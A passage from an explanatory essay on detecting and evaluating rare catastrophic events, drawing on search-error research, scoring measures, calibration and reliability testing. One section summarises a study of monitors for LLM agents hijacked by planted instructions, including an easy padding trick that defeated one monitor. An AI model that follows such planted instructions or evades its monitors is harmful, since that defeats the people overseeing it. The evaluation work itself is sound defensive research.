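*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) replicated this result. Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 people to look for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds, and gave half of them a key that reversed their previous answer. People without the key missed 10% of tools when half the displays contained one and 31% when 2% did. People with the key missed 4% and 10%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many had evidently noticed the tool just after answering "absent". Fleck and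 Mitroff did not expect radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, to make this kind of error.

Radiologists also missed more cancers when cancer was rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory. The two settings differed in other ways too, but radiologists seem unlikely to have taken less care over patients they believed were real.

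*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not measurably change. Small studies found the largest increases in reluctance, so publication bias may have inflated the average, but reluctance almost certainly does increase.

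If an event becomes less likely and the stakes stay the same, it is correct to raise the threshold. Evans and colleagues accept that doing so is probably useful in most of life. But people seem to raise the threshold for rare events without weighing the losses, which is a mistake when a missed event would do so much harm that the threshold should stay low.

Feedback affects how far people adjust. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this nearly always means learning that nothing was there. Missile crews get similar feedback after each alarm. Reviewers who never learn the outcome may shift in the opposite direction, at least on borderline cases. In experiments by Levari and colleagues, people without feedback counted more things as members of a category as its clear members became rarer.

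Most of these experiments used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of cases, far more often than a catastrophe would. Airport Scanner, a smartphone game, provides data on rarer targets. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players found only 27% of the illegal items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, compared with 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time. Players of a game have less reason to be careful than professionals, but a reviewer who sees one real case in 1,000 may still miss more than 30% of the real cases.

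### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated verdict without checking it properly. It makes people more likely to believe false alarms, which is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. People may also stop looking for problems when there is no alarm, and so miss those the system failed to detect.

The reviewer's judgment is then no longer independent of the detector's, as with two sensors that share a fault. Suppose a reviewer who studies flagged cases without knowing the detector's verdict would confirm 70% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones, giving confirmation a likelihood ratio of 70. If the same reviewer sees the verdict first and tends to accept it, the figures might be 95% and 50%. The reviewer now misses far fewer real events, but confirmation multiplies the odds by only 1.9. Miss rates alone can therefore make a deferential reviewer look excellent,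 since someone who approved every alert would miss nothing that the detector caught but would add no information.

Automation bias and rarity may also interact. According to a research grant summary on Grantome, AI tools for searches such as breast cancer screening have proved less effective in practice than theory predicts. The researchers hypothesised that this is partly because targets are rare, and proposed to test it.

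### How a reviewer changes the error rates

For every 100 real events, the detector described earlier raises 99 real alerts and 100,000 false ones. If a reviewer examines them all and dismisses 30% of the real ones, as the radiologists did in the clinic, the reviewer passes on alerts for only about 69 of the 100 events, and the sensitivity of the whole system falls from 99% to 69%. The benefit of the review depends on how many false alerts the reviewer dismisses.

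| False alerts the reviewer passes on | Real events caught | False alarms left | Share of remaining alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (no review) | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 20% | 69 | 20,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 69 | 1,000 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 69 | 100 | 41% |

The radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy mammograms that Evans and colleagues inserted. A reviewer with that record would miss 30 real events and still pass on nearly 300 false alarms for each real event caught. The problem would not show up in overall accuracy, because a reviewer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time.

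A dismissal is also weak evidence that nothing is wrong. At a pass rate of 1%, the reviewer dismisses 99,000 false alerts and about 30 real ones, so a dismissed alert has about a one in 3,300 chance of being real, down from one in 1,000 before review. Silence from a second working sensor would be much stronger evidence. With the illustrative losses used earlier for shelter and evacuation, people should still shelter for an hour after a dismissal, because if the event is real, sheltering averts a loss 35,000 times the loss it causes. They should call off a three-day evacuation, for which the ratio is only about 2,400.

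A second reviewer could recover many of the real events that the first dismisses. If either could forward an alert and their errors were independent, the pair would dismiss only 9% of real events, but they would forward nearly twice as many false alarms as one reviewer. Both would be looking for the same rare events, however, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites conflicting studies on whether a second searcher reduces the low-prevalence effect. A second reviewer would also add considerable labour, since one reviewer, at five minutes per alert, already spends about 83 hours for each real event in the queue.

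It may be better to improve the queue. The low-prevalence effect depends on how often real events appear among the cases a reviewer sees, and the detector's threshold controls that. Suppose that a stricter threshold lowered the detector's sensitivity to 90% but made half of its alerts real, and that the reviewer then missed 12% of the real ones, as the radiologists did in the laboratory. The system would catch 79% of events instead of 69%, and the reviewer would have far fewer alerts to read. Few detectors could become so precise while losing so little sensitivity, but the example shows why designers should not set the threshold as if the reviewer's performance were fixed.

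### Is a human in the loop enough?

Those who consider human review a sufficient safeguard can cite the officers who rejected false missile warnings between 1979 and 1983, and the nurses who reached the children who needed help within a minute. People can notice when a report makes no sense, and they often have information that the detector lacks.

The nurses' example is stronger evidence than the missile example. Fifty of the nurses' alarms needed action, so the researchers could check how the nurses handled real ones. None of the missile alarms came from a real attack, so they show that officers could reject false warnings but not whether they would have accepted a real one. For a catastrophe that has never happened, nobody knows what share of real alarms reviewers would dismiss, and the research on rare targets gives reason to fear that it is large.

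How much review helps depends on whether reviewers have time and a way to use it. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers caught most of their slips when they could change an answer, but Becker and colleagues note that merely forcing people to wait before answering does not eliminate the low-prevalence effect. A President who has three minutes after a submarine launch can do little more than accept or reject what the officers report.

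Access to the raw data matters at least as much. A nurse can look at the child, and the officers of 1979 and 1980 could check the sensors directly. A reviewer who sees only a score and a verdict has little to judge by except how rare such events are, which the detector's designers could have already factored into the threshold.

Practice with known positives also helps, within limits. Becker and colleagues mixed extra displays with known targets into a search for rare letters and told people afterwards where the target had been. People found more of the ordinary rare targets, and false alarms did not increase. (An earlier method, which used bursts of frequent targets, did increase false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.) But when people searched for two letters and practised on only one, they got no better at finding the other.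 Eye tracking suggested that practice had drawn their gaze towards shapes like the practised letter without making them inspect more of the display. Reviewers who train on an imagined catastrophe may likewise get better at spotting that one but not one that looks different.

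## How to score a detector of rare events

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast twice a day whether tornadoes would form in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. He reported that more than 95% of his forecasts were correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) combines his published counts in one table.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
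|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Accuracy is the share of all forecasts that are right. Finley's accuracy was 96.6%, or 2,708 out of 2,803. Two months after his paper appeared, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. That person would have missed all 51 tornadoes, while Finley predicted 28 of them.

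A detector that never raises an alarm makes one mistake per real event. Each true alarm removes one of those mistakes and each false alarm adds one, so a detector is more accurate than one that never raises an alarm only if more than half of its alarms are real. Accuracy gives a missed catastrophe, such as a tornado, the same weight as a false alarm, though few people consider the two equally bad.

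Finley's critics proposed other scores. The philosopher C. S. Peirce treated the forecasts as a mix of an infallible forecaster's predictions and a random one's, and used the infallible forecaster's share as the score. This equals sensitivity minus the false positive rate, which is 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523 for Finley. Gilbert discounted the tornadoes that Finley would have predicted by luck and got 0.216. Peirce's score barely distinguishes between tiny false positive rates. A detector with 99% sensitivity scores 0.989 if its false positive rate is one in 1,000 and 0.990 if it is one in a million. For a one-in-a-million event, however, its precision would be 0.1% in the first case and 50% in the second.

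Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, divided the odds of a tornado after a "tornado" forecast (28 to 72) by the odds after a "no tornado" forecast (23 to 2,680). The result is 45, so Finley clearly had some skill. But CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, wrongly describes this figure as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit rather than a false alarm. The same page correctly states that 72% of tornado forecasts were false alarms.

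Even the count of false alarms is uncertain. Finley had just over 800 reporting stations and considered them too few, so some of his 72 false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported.

### Curves and the areas under them

Finley's table describes one threshold. A detector that gives each case a score has a different table for every threshold, and two kinds of curve summarise these tables.

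The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it, AUROC, is the probability that the detector scores a random positive above a random negative. It is 0.5 for a detector that assigns scores at random and 1 for a perfect one, whatever the base rate.

The precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity, which is also called recall. The area under this curve (AUPRC) is 1 for a perfect detector and equals the test set's base rate for a detector that guesses at random. Random guessing therefore scores 0.5 on a balanced test set and 0.09 on one with ten negatives for every positive.

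Engineers can also report the sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1%, which is a single point on the ROC curve. The table compares what each measure leaves out.

| Measure | Value if the detector guesses | Does it depend on the test set's base rate? | What it hides when positives are rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.5 | No | The number of false alarms per true alarm, and performance at very low false positive rates |
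| AUPRC | The base rate | Yes | Precision at any other base rate, or at the threshold in use |
| Sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate | The chosen rate | No | Whether the chosen rate is low enough for the event |

Few alarms are real unless the false positive rate is close to the base rate, so scoring a detector at a fixed false positive rate of 1% is uninformative for an event that occurs in one case out of 10,000.

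### The dispute over AUROC and AUPRC

*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) argued that ROC curves mislead when positives are rare. One of its simulated detectors catches half of the positives at a threshold where it wrongly flags 16% of the negatives. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, it raises 500 true alarms and 160 false ones. With the same 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives, it raises 1,600 false alarms, and its precision falls from 76% to 24%. The ROC curve is the same in both cases, but the precision-recall curve shows the drop.

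They also simulated two detectors, each with an AUROC of 0.8. The first gives its highest scores almost only to positives, while the second is better at giving its lowest scores to negatives. The score distributions imply that, at a false positive rate of one in 1,000, the first catches about 18% of positives and the second only 0.4%. For rare events, this difference matters far more than the AUROC they share.

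The choice of measure can also change which detector looks best. Saito and Rehmsmeier tested programs that search for one kind of gene, using 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates from a roundworm. The program with the highest AUROC, 0.886, had an AUPRC of 0.054, while another with an AUROC of 0.772 had an AUPRC of 0.106.

Many researchers concluded from such results that AUPRC is the better measure whenever positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, rejected that rule. They wrote both areas in terms of the false positive rate, FPR, at a threshold t equal to the score of a randomly chosen positive:

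AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − P(negative) × E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

E[ ] is the average over all positives. AUPRC differs from AUROC mainly in dividing by P(score > t), the share of all cases that score above the threshold. This share is small at high thresholds, so AUPRC penalises a false positive near the top of the ranking much more than one further down, while AUROC penalises them equally.

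Suppose a detector ranks 100 cases and puts the only two positives in 2nd and 51st place. Moving either positive up one place raises the AUROC from 0.745 to 0.750. Moving the higher one to 1st place raises the AUPRC from 0.27 to 0.52, but moving the lower one to 50th place hardly changes it.

McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUPRC when false positives are the bigger problem, as when a drug company can test only a few molecules, and AUROC when missed cases are, as in cancer screening. They also proved that, under certain conditions, AUPRC gives more weight to improvements in groups where positives are common than in groups where they are rare. In one simulation, they gave two groups base rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly chose the change that most improved overall AUPRC, which made performance worse on the group with the 1% rate. Tuning a detector this way could likewise make it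 worse at finding the rarest kind of danger.

They found 424 papers that claimed AUPRC is better for rare positives, 167 of them without a citation. The claim has continued to appear since they criticized it. *VAE-Inf* (2026), for instance, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for it.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Saito and Rehmsmeier asked which plot shows users how reliable the alarms will be, and McDermott and colleagues asked which single number should decide between models. McDermott and colleagues' mathematics is convincing on the second question, but their advice to use AUROC when misses are very harmful depends on users then setting a low threshold. For a one-in-a-million event, this is practical only if responding to an alarm takes few resources. If people must investigate every alarm, they can look only at the very top of the ranking, however harmful a miss would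 be, and AUROC gives that region almost no weight.

*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a report on a contest to detect early cancer of the oesophagus, points out that neither area shows how many false alarms people will have to handle. Sensitivity at a false positive rate near the base rate is usually more useful.

### Scores for increasingly rare events

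An event can become rarer in two ways. The same event may happen less often, in which case sensitivity and the false positive rate need not change. Or people may define the event more strictly, for instance by counting only heavier rainfall, which usually makes it harder to predict. As the definition gets stricter, most scores approach a trivial value such as 0 or infinity, so they can't show whether one forecaster handles extremes better than another.

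Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, designed two scores that avoid this. With H for sensitivity and F for the false positive rate, the simpler one is

EDI = (log F − log H) / (log F + log H)

EDI is 0 for random forecasts and 1 for perfect ones. The other score, SEDI, adds terms in log(1 − F) and log(1 − H) so that it stays the same if the labels "event" and "non-event" are swapped. An older score by Stephenson and others also avoided collapsing as events became rarer, but forecasters could get a perfect score by always predicting the event. It also changed with the base rate. In one example, H and F stayed at 0.55 and 0.05 as events became more common, yet the older score fell from 0.59 to 0.34 while EDI stayed at 0.67.

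EDI measures how fast performance declines as events become rarer, so it doesn't collapse. Ferro and Stephenson applied it to 6,266 six-hour rainfall forecasts for Eskdalemuir in Scotland. As they raised the amount of rain that counted as an event, the score settled near two-thirds. A score of two-thirds means sensitivity (H) is proportional to the false-alarm rate (F) to the power 0.2. When events become ten times rarer, sensitivity therefore falls by about 37%, compared with 90% for random forecasts.

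These figures hold only if the forecaster first adjusts the threshold until there are as many alarms as events. Ferro and Stephenson insist on this step, which makes the scores hard to use for catastrophes. A missile warning centre deliberately accepts many more alarms than attacks, so the score would describe a threshold that nobody intends to use. Without the adjustment, EDI barely reflects false alarms. Of the two detectors with 99% sensitivity, the one with a false positive rate of one in 1,000 would score 0.997, and the one with a rate of one in a million would score 0.999. No version of the score can be calculated without real events, because H is then undefined.

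### Detectors of hijacked AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks by calling tools such as e-mail, payment services and web browsers. An attacker can redirect an agent, for instance to send money, by planting instructions in a message or web page that it reads. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studied detectors that read the record of a finished session and flag possible hijackings for an analyst. In eleven earlier evaluations, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share.

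Abbasi and colleagues mainly used AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic sessions involving e-mail, banking, the web, coding and medicine. The test set had 831 attacked sessions and 825 harmless ones, of which 225 were "hard negatives" that resemble attacks. For the detectors they trained, they chose the threshold that caught 80% of the attacks in the training data and kept it for every test. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a publicly released monitor that uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's request, with its built-in decision rule. They then calculated what precision would be if 2% of sessions were hijacked.

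| Detector | AUROC | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tool counts and behaviour | 0.879 | 77% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| Classifier that reads the full text | 0.999 | 76% | 0 of 825 | At least 77% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 85% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
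| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

At a 2% base rate, the logistic regression would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one, even though its AUROC was 0.879 and about 80% of its alerts were true on a test set split evenly between events and non-events.

Precision also depended on the choice of harmless sessions. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of hard negatives. At a 2% base rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless sessions were ordinary, 7.6% with the test set's mixture, and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. That is a threefold difference with the same detector, attacks and base rate. A test full of hard negatives may therefore underestimate precision in everyday use, while a test with none probably overestimates it.

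The text classifier's near-perfect result did not carry over to AgentDojo, a collection of recorded runs by real AI models, where its AUROC was 0.520, hardly better than guessing. It had apparently learned how the AgentDrift sessions were written. For example, the string "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless training sessions but in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones. None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift ranked AgentDojo sessions better than chance.

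AlignmentCheck, which had been trained on neither collection, did much better on AgentDojo. Its AUROC was nearly the same with Llama (0.930) and Claude (0.934), but it flagged 17.3% of harmless sessions with Llama and only 3.8% with Claude. At a 2% base rate, its precision would therefore be 9.6% with Llama and 32% with Claude.

The study is limited because AgentDrift is synthetic, most of the detectors were simple ones that Abbasi and colleagues built themselves, and they assumed the 2% base rate. They did not test attackers who adapt to a detector, but they showed that adapting could be easy. When they added 1,200 characters to the text that carried the planted instructions, the logistic regression's sensitivity fell from 77% to 3%.

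### Reporting precision over a range of base rates

Abbasi and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate precision from the two measured error rates. The same calculation works for any base rate, so evaluators don't need to run a new test for each one.

Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, recommend reporting the result for a plausible range of base rates, because the true rate is seldom known. They study attacks in which people use AI-generated voices or video to impersonate someone on a call. They consider a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of these attacks and interrupts 1% of legitimate calls, and a stronger one that interrupts only 0.1%. The table gives the precision of both defences and of two of the hijacked-agent detectors.

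| Detector | Precision at 10% | At 2% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 31% | 7.6% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Sequence network | 63% | 24% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| Imagined call defence | 91% | 65% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| Stronger call defence | 99% | 95% | 47% | 8.3% |

The first three detectors would raise mostly false alarms if attacks make up anywhere from 0.01% to 0.1% of cases.

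The calculation assumes that real attacks and harmless cases look the same in use as they did in the test. Abbasi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the false positive rate separately for each kind of harmless case, so that users can weight the rates by their own mix of cases. Ho and colleagues suggest separate base rates for different types of request, since a demand for a bank transfer is more likely to be fraudulent than a routine call. Checking only high-value requests raises the base rate among the cases checked, and therefore the precision.

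Engineers can adjust AUPRC in the same way, by recalculating precision at every threshold for a chosen base rate. This makes scores comparable across test sets with different base rates. At a base rate of 2%, the logistic regression's adjusted AUPRC is 0.232, compared with 0.022 for guessing.

### Correcting probabilities for a changed base rate

Some detectors output a probability instead of just raising an alarm. Such a detector is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, one in 1,000 of the cases it rates at 0.1% should be real. Training often makes a detector poorly calibrated. Because positives are scarce, engineers may keep all of them and discard most of the negatives at random, and a model trained on the remaining sample overestimates the probability of the event.

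If β is the share of negatives that they kept and p is the probability the model states, the corrected probability is

βp / (1 − p + βp)

*Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) credits this formula to Dal Pozzolo and colleagues. The formula is simpler in odds: the corrected odds are β times the stated odds. Discarding negatives at random multiplies the starting odds by 1/β and leaves every likelihood ratio unchanged, so multiplying the stated odds by β reverses the effect.

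For a one-in-a-million event and a balanced training sample, β is 1/999,999. If the model's output is 99.9%, or odds of 999 to 1, the corrected probability is about one in 1,000. If the output is 99%, the corrected probability is about one in 10,000. An error of less than one percentage point in the output thus becomes a tenfold error after correction. The formula can't fix such errors, because it is exact only if the model is perfectly calibrated on its training sample.

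Correcting a detector's probabilities for a new base rate requires that only the base rate has changed, a condition called label shift. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) notes that AUROC must then be the same before and after the change, which gives a simple test. The logistic regression's AUROC fell from 0.879 on AgentDrift to 0.473 on AgentDojo, so correcting for the base rate alone could not have made its probabilities right.

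The condition also fails when engineers balance the sample with artificial positives. A common method, SMOTE, creates new positives by interpolating between real ones. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that the correction did not improve calibration after SMOTE, because the artificial cases had changed what a typical positive looked like. Adjusting the probabilities to fit separate real data restored calibration but lowered the average AUROC from 0.863 to 0.835. This remedy also needs real positives that the model has not seen, which developers of catastrophe detectors lack.

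### Models fitted to very few events

Political scientists face the same problem when they study wars. King and Zeng (2001) warned in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* that logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events. Their method combines three corrections.

One adjusts for a sample that contains too many events. If the true share of events is τ and the share in the sample is y, it subtracts

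ln{[(1 − τ) / τ] × [y / (1 − y)]}

from the model's intercept, the constant term in its log-odds. This is the base rate correction in another form. For a balanced sample and a one-in-a-million event it subtracts about 13.8. Zelig, a statistics package that implements the method, also accepts a lower and an upper limit for τ, which suits events whose base rate nobody knows exactly.

Another correction addresses a bias that comes from having few events. In a logistic regression with only an intercept, the estimated log-odds are too low by about 1/(2k) on average, where k is the number of events. With 20 events the estimated odds are about 2.5% too low, and with 200 events about 0.25%. Models with more inputs can have larger errors. Allison (2012) stresses in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* that the size of the bias depends on the number of events, not on how rare they are. In his examples,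 20 events in 1,000 cases are a problem but 2,000 in 100,000 are not, though the base rate is 2% in both.

The remaining correction accounts for uncertainty in the model itself and usually raises small probabilities. If the true probability is equally likely to be one in 100 or one in 10,000, the sensible estimate is their average, about one in 200, which is higher than their midpoint on a logarithmic scale, one in 1,000.

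Later statisticians have preferred to correct the bias from few events with a method named after David Firth. *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression*, a set of teaching notes, recommends this method and reports that King and Zeng's overcorrects somewhat in samples of fewer than 200 cases. In the simplest case, Firth's method adds half a case to each cell of the two-by-two table. This stabilises the estimates but pulls predicted probabilities towards 50%, so for rare events they are too high unless the analyst adjusts them afterwards.

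### Why calibration is hard to check in the extreme tail

Checking a stated probability of one in 100,000 requires collecting many cases that were given that probability and counting how many turn out to be real. If the detector is perfectly calibrated, 100,000 such cases will contain one real event on average, and there is a 37% chance that they contain none. *Verification for deterministic forecasts of rare, binary events* (Ferro, 2007) describes the same difficulty in weather forecasting, where having few observed events leaves the quality of the forecasts uncertain.

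Expected calibration error, the usual summary of calibration, can also mislead. To compute it, engineers group cases by predicted probability and average the gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency of the event, weighting each group by its size. Suppose the detector from the first example, which raises about 100,000 alarms in 100 million cases, assigns a probability of 99% to each alarm and is perfectly calibrated otherwise. Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real, so the probability assigned to each alarm is about 1,000 times too high. But alarms make up 0.1% of all cases, so the expected calibration error is only about 0.001, which looks excellent. Engineers should therefore measure calibration among the alarms separately.

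When no real event has ever occurred, tests on harmless cases can show how often the detector raises false alarms, but they can't show how often it would catch a real event. The base rate also remains a matter of judgement.

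## How much testing can prove about a detector

A detector that raises no alarm on 1,000 harmless cases may still have a false positive rate of 1 in 2,000, since a detector with that rate would pass the same test 61% of the time. Statisticians summarise such a result with a confidence bound, the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with it. If a test produces no errors, the bound depends only on the number of cases.

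### The rule of three

Suppose that a detector makes an error on each case with probability p, independently of the other cases.

1. The chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − p)^n.
2. The 95% bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
3. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
4. If p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true error rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of such tests would end without an error. The probability that the rate is below 3/n also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test, so it need not be 95%.

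The rule applies to both kinds of error. (The first row of the table uses the exact formula, because the approximation is poor for so few cases.)

| Cases without an error | If all are harmless, the false positive rate is below | If all are real events, sensitivity is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 30 | 10% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 99% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.999% |

Showing that a false positive rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 harmless cases without an alarm. Showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million, which is 5.7 years without a false alarm for a detector that checks its sensors once a minute. A single false alarm raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. A detector with a true rate of 1 in a million, ten times better than the 1 in 100,000 target, still has a 26% chance of failing the test by raising at least one alarm in 300,000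 harmless cases.

Abbasi and colleagues tested a text classifier on hijacked AI agents, and it raised no false alarms on 825 harmless sessions. This shows only that its false positive rate is below about 0.36%. If attackers hijacked one session in 10,000, a false positive rate of 0.36% would make 98% of its alarms false.

The rule also applies to time. If a system runs for T years without a false alarm, its false alarm frequency is below 3/T a year. NORAD held no threat assessment conferences from 1981 to 1983, but three years without one show only that the average was below one a year.

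Sensitivity is harder to establish because real events are scarce. A detector that misses 45% of real events would still catch five in a row one time in 20, so catching five out of five shows only that sensitivity exceeds about 55%. Showing that it exceeds 99% would require catching about 300 out of 300. That is far fewer than the number of harmless cases needed to test the false positive rate, but there have not been 300 nuclear attacks to test on. With no real events, n is zero and the formula can't rule out any sensitivity, however low. Testers can use simulated attacks instead, but the bound then applies only to attacks like the simulated ones.

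### Test cases must resemble real use

The rule of three assumes that testers draw cases at random from the mix the detector will meet in use. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes the same point about software in general. It notes that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody could predict a program's reliability in one environment by testing it in another. An attacker makes this worse by choosing cases deliberately, so a random sample of past cases can't represent future attacks.

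The cases must also be independent, so the number of different conditions matters more than the number of checks. A detector that checks once a minute would complete 300,000 checks in about seven months, but many of them would take place in nearly the same conditions. A trial that ran from October to April would also miss September, the month when sunlight apparently set off Petrov's false alarm.

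Finally, the detector must stay the same. Engineers who fix a fault may introduce a new one, and Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability. Engineers gain confidence in the fix by running the new version for a long time without a failure. Retraining a detector after each false alarm has the same drawback, because the earlier record belongs to a different detector.

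### Why testing cannot establish ultra-high reliability

Some systems have to fail so rarely that no practical test could confirm it. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours for passenger aircraft. This is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a similar requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. The two papers support much the same argument:

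1. A life-critical system must have an extremely low failure rate.
2. Software fails because of design faults, and particular combinations of inputs trigger them. Success on one input does not guarantee success on a similar one, so engineers have to estimate the failure rate by watching the software run.
3. Confirming a very low failure rate this way takes longer than the average time between failures.
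4. Finding and fixing faults during the test does not shorten it enough.
5. Running several programs in parallel helps only as far as their failures are independent, and no feasible test can establish independence at such low rates.
6. Testing therefore cannot show that the system meets its requirement.

For the third premise, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait on average to see one failure. The wait would be about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They added that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement would take about three times as much running time, without any failure.

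The fourth premise is a reply to engineers who hope to extrapolate from the faults they have already fixed. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as testers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement once testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the same experiment, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

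Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing them helps less. In their data from a command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures, and after 130 it was 71 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

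Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives only one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years. Engineers can test many detectors this way by replaying stored records much faster than the events happened, but they still need enough different records. From Hellman's estimate, the prior probability of a missile attack in any ten minutes of a calm period is about 1 in 5.3 million. Showing that a warning system's false positive rate is that low would take about 300 years of independent data.

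### Evidence other than test results

Engineers usually know something about a system before testing it, such as how well similar designs have worked. They can use Bayes' rule to combine this knowledge with the test results, but they must assign a prior probability to every possible error rate, and those probabilities are hard to justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only a partial belief and assume the least favourable prior that fits it.

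Suppose that engineers are 90% confident that a detector's false positive rate is at most one in a million, and want to be 95% confident that it is at most 1 in 100,000. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly one in a million and a 10% chance that it is just above 1 in 100,000. After n harmless cases without an alarm, their confidence that the detector meets the target is

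0.9e^(−n/1,000,000) / [0.9e^(−n/1,000,000) + 0.1e^(−n/100,000)]

Confidence reaches 95% after about 83,000 cases. Starting with 50% confidence instead of 90% would have required about 327,000, slightly more than under the rule of three. The reduction comes entirely from the prior belief, so that belief needs good evidence. A test that is short compared with the target hardly changes that belief. Without real events to test on, confidence in the detector's sensitivity doesn't change at all.

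Engineers can also design systems that are easier to check. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers should keep the number of interacting parts low, make failures simple to model and choose a structure that suits mathematical proof. When NORAD redesigned its line check after June 1980, it similarly removed one cause of false alarms without having to measure how often it would produce them.

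A proof can cover every possible input, including those nobody thought to test, but it can only show that a program meets a precise specification. Engineers could prove that each outgoing message matches the data it came from, which is the kind of check NORAD lacked. But they can't prove that a detector will recognise every act of deception, because nobody can specify deception precisely in terms of text or internal activity.

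Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining different kinds of evidence lets engineers justify claims of higher reliability, but not the ultra-high reliability that some systems require. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category of software, even though another part of the standard acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

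### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare event by deliberately making the event common and then correcting for the change. It has four steps:

1. Choose a "proposal" distribution q that produces the event much more often than the normal distribution p.
2. Draw cases from q and check which ones are events.
3. Give each event x the weight p(x) / q(x), its normal probability divided by its probability under q.
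4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of draws.

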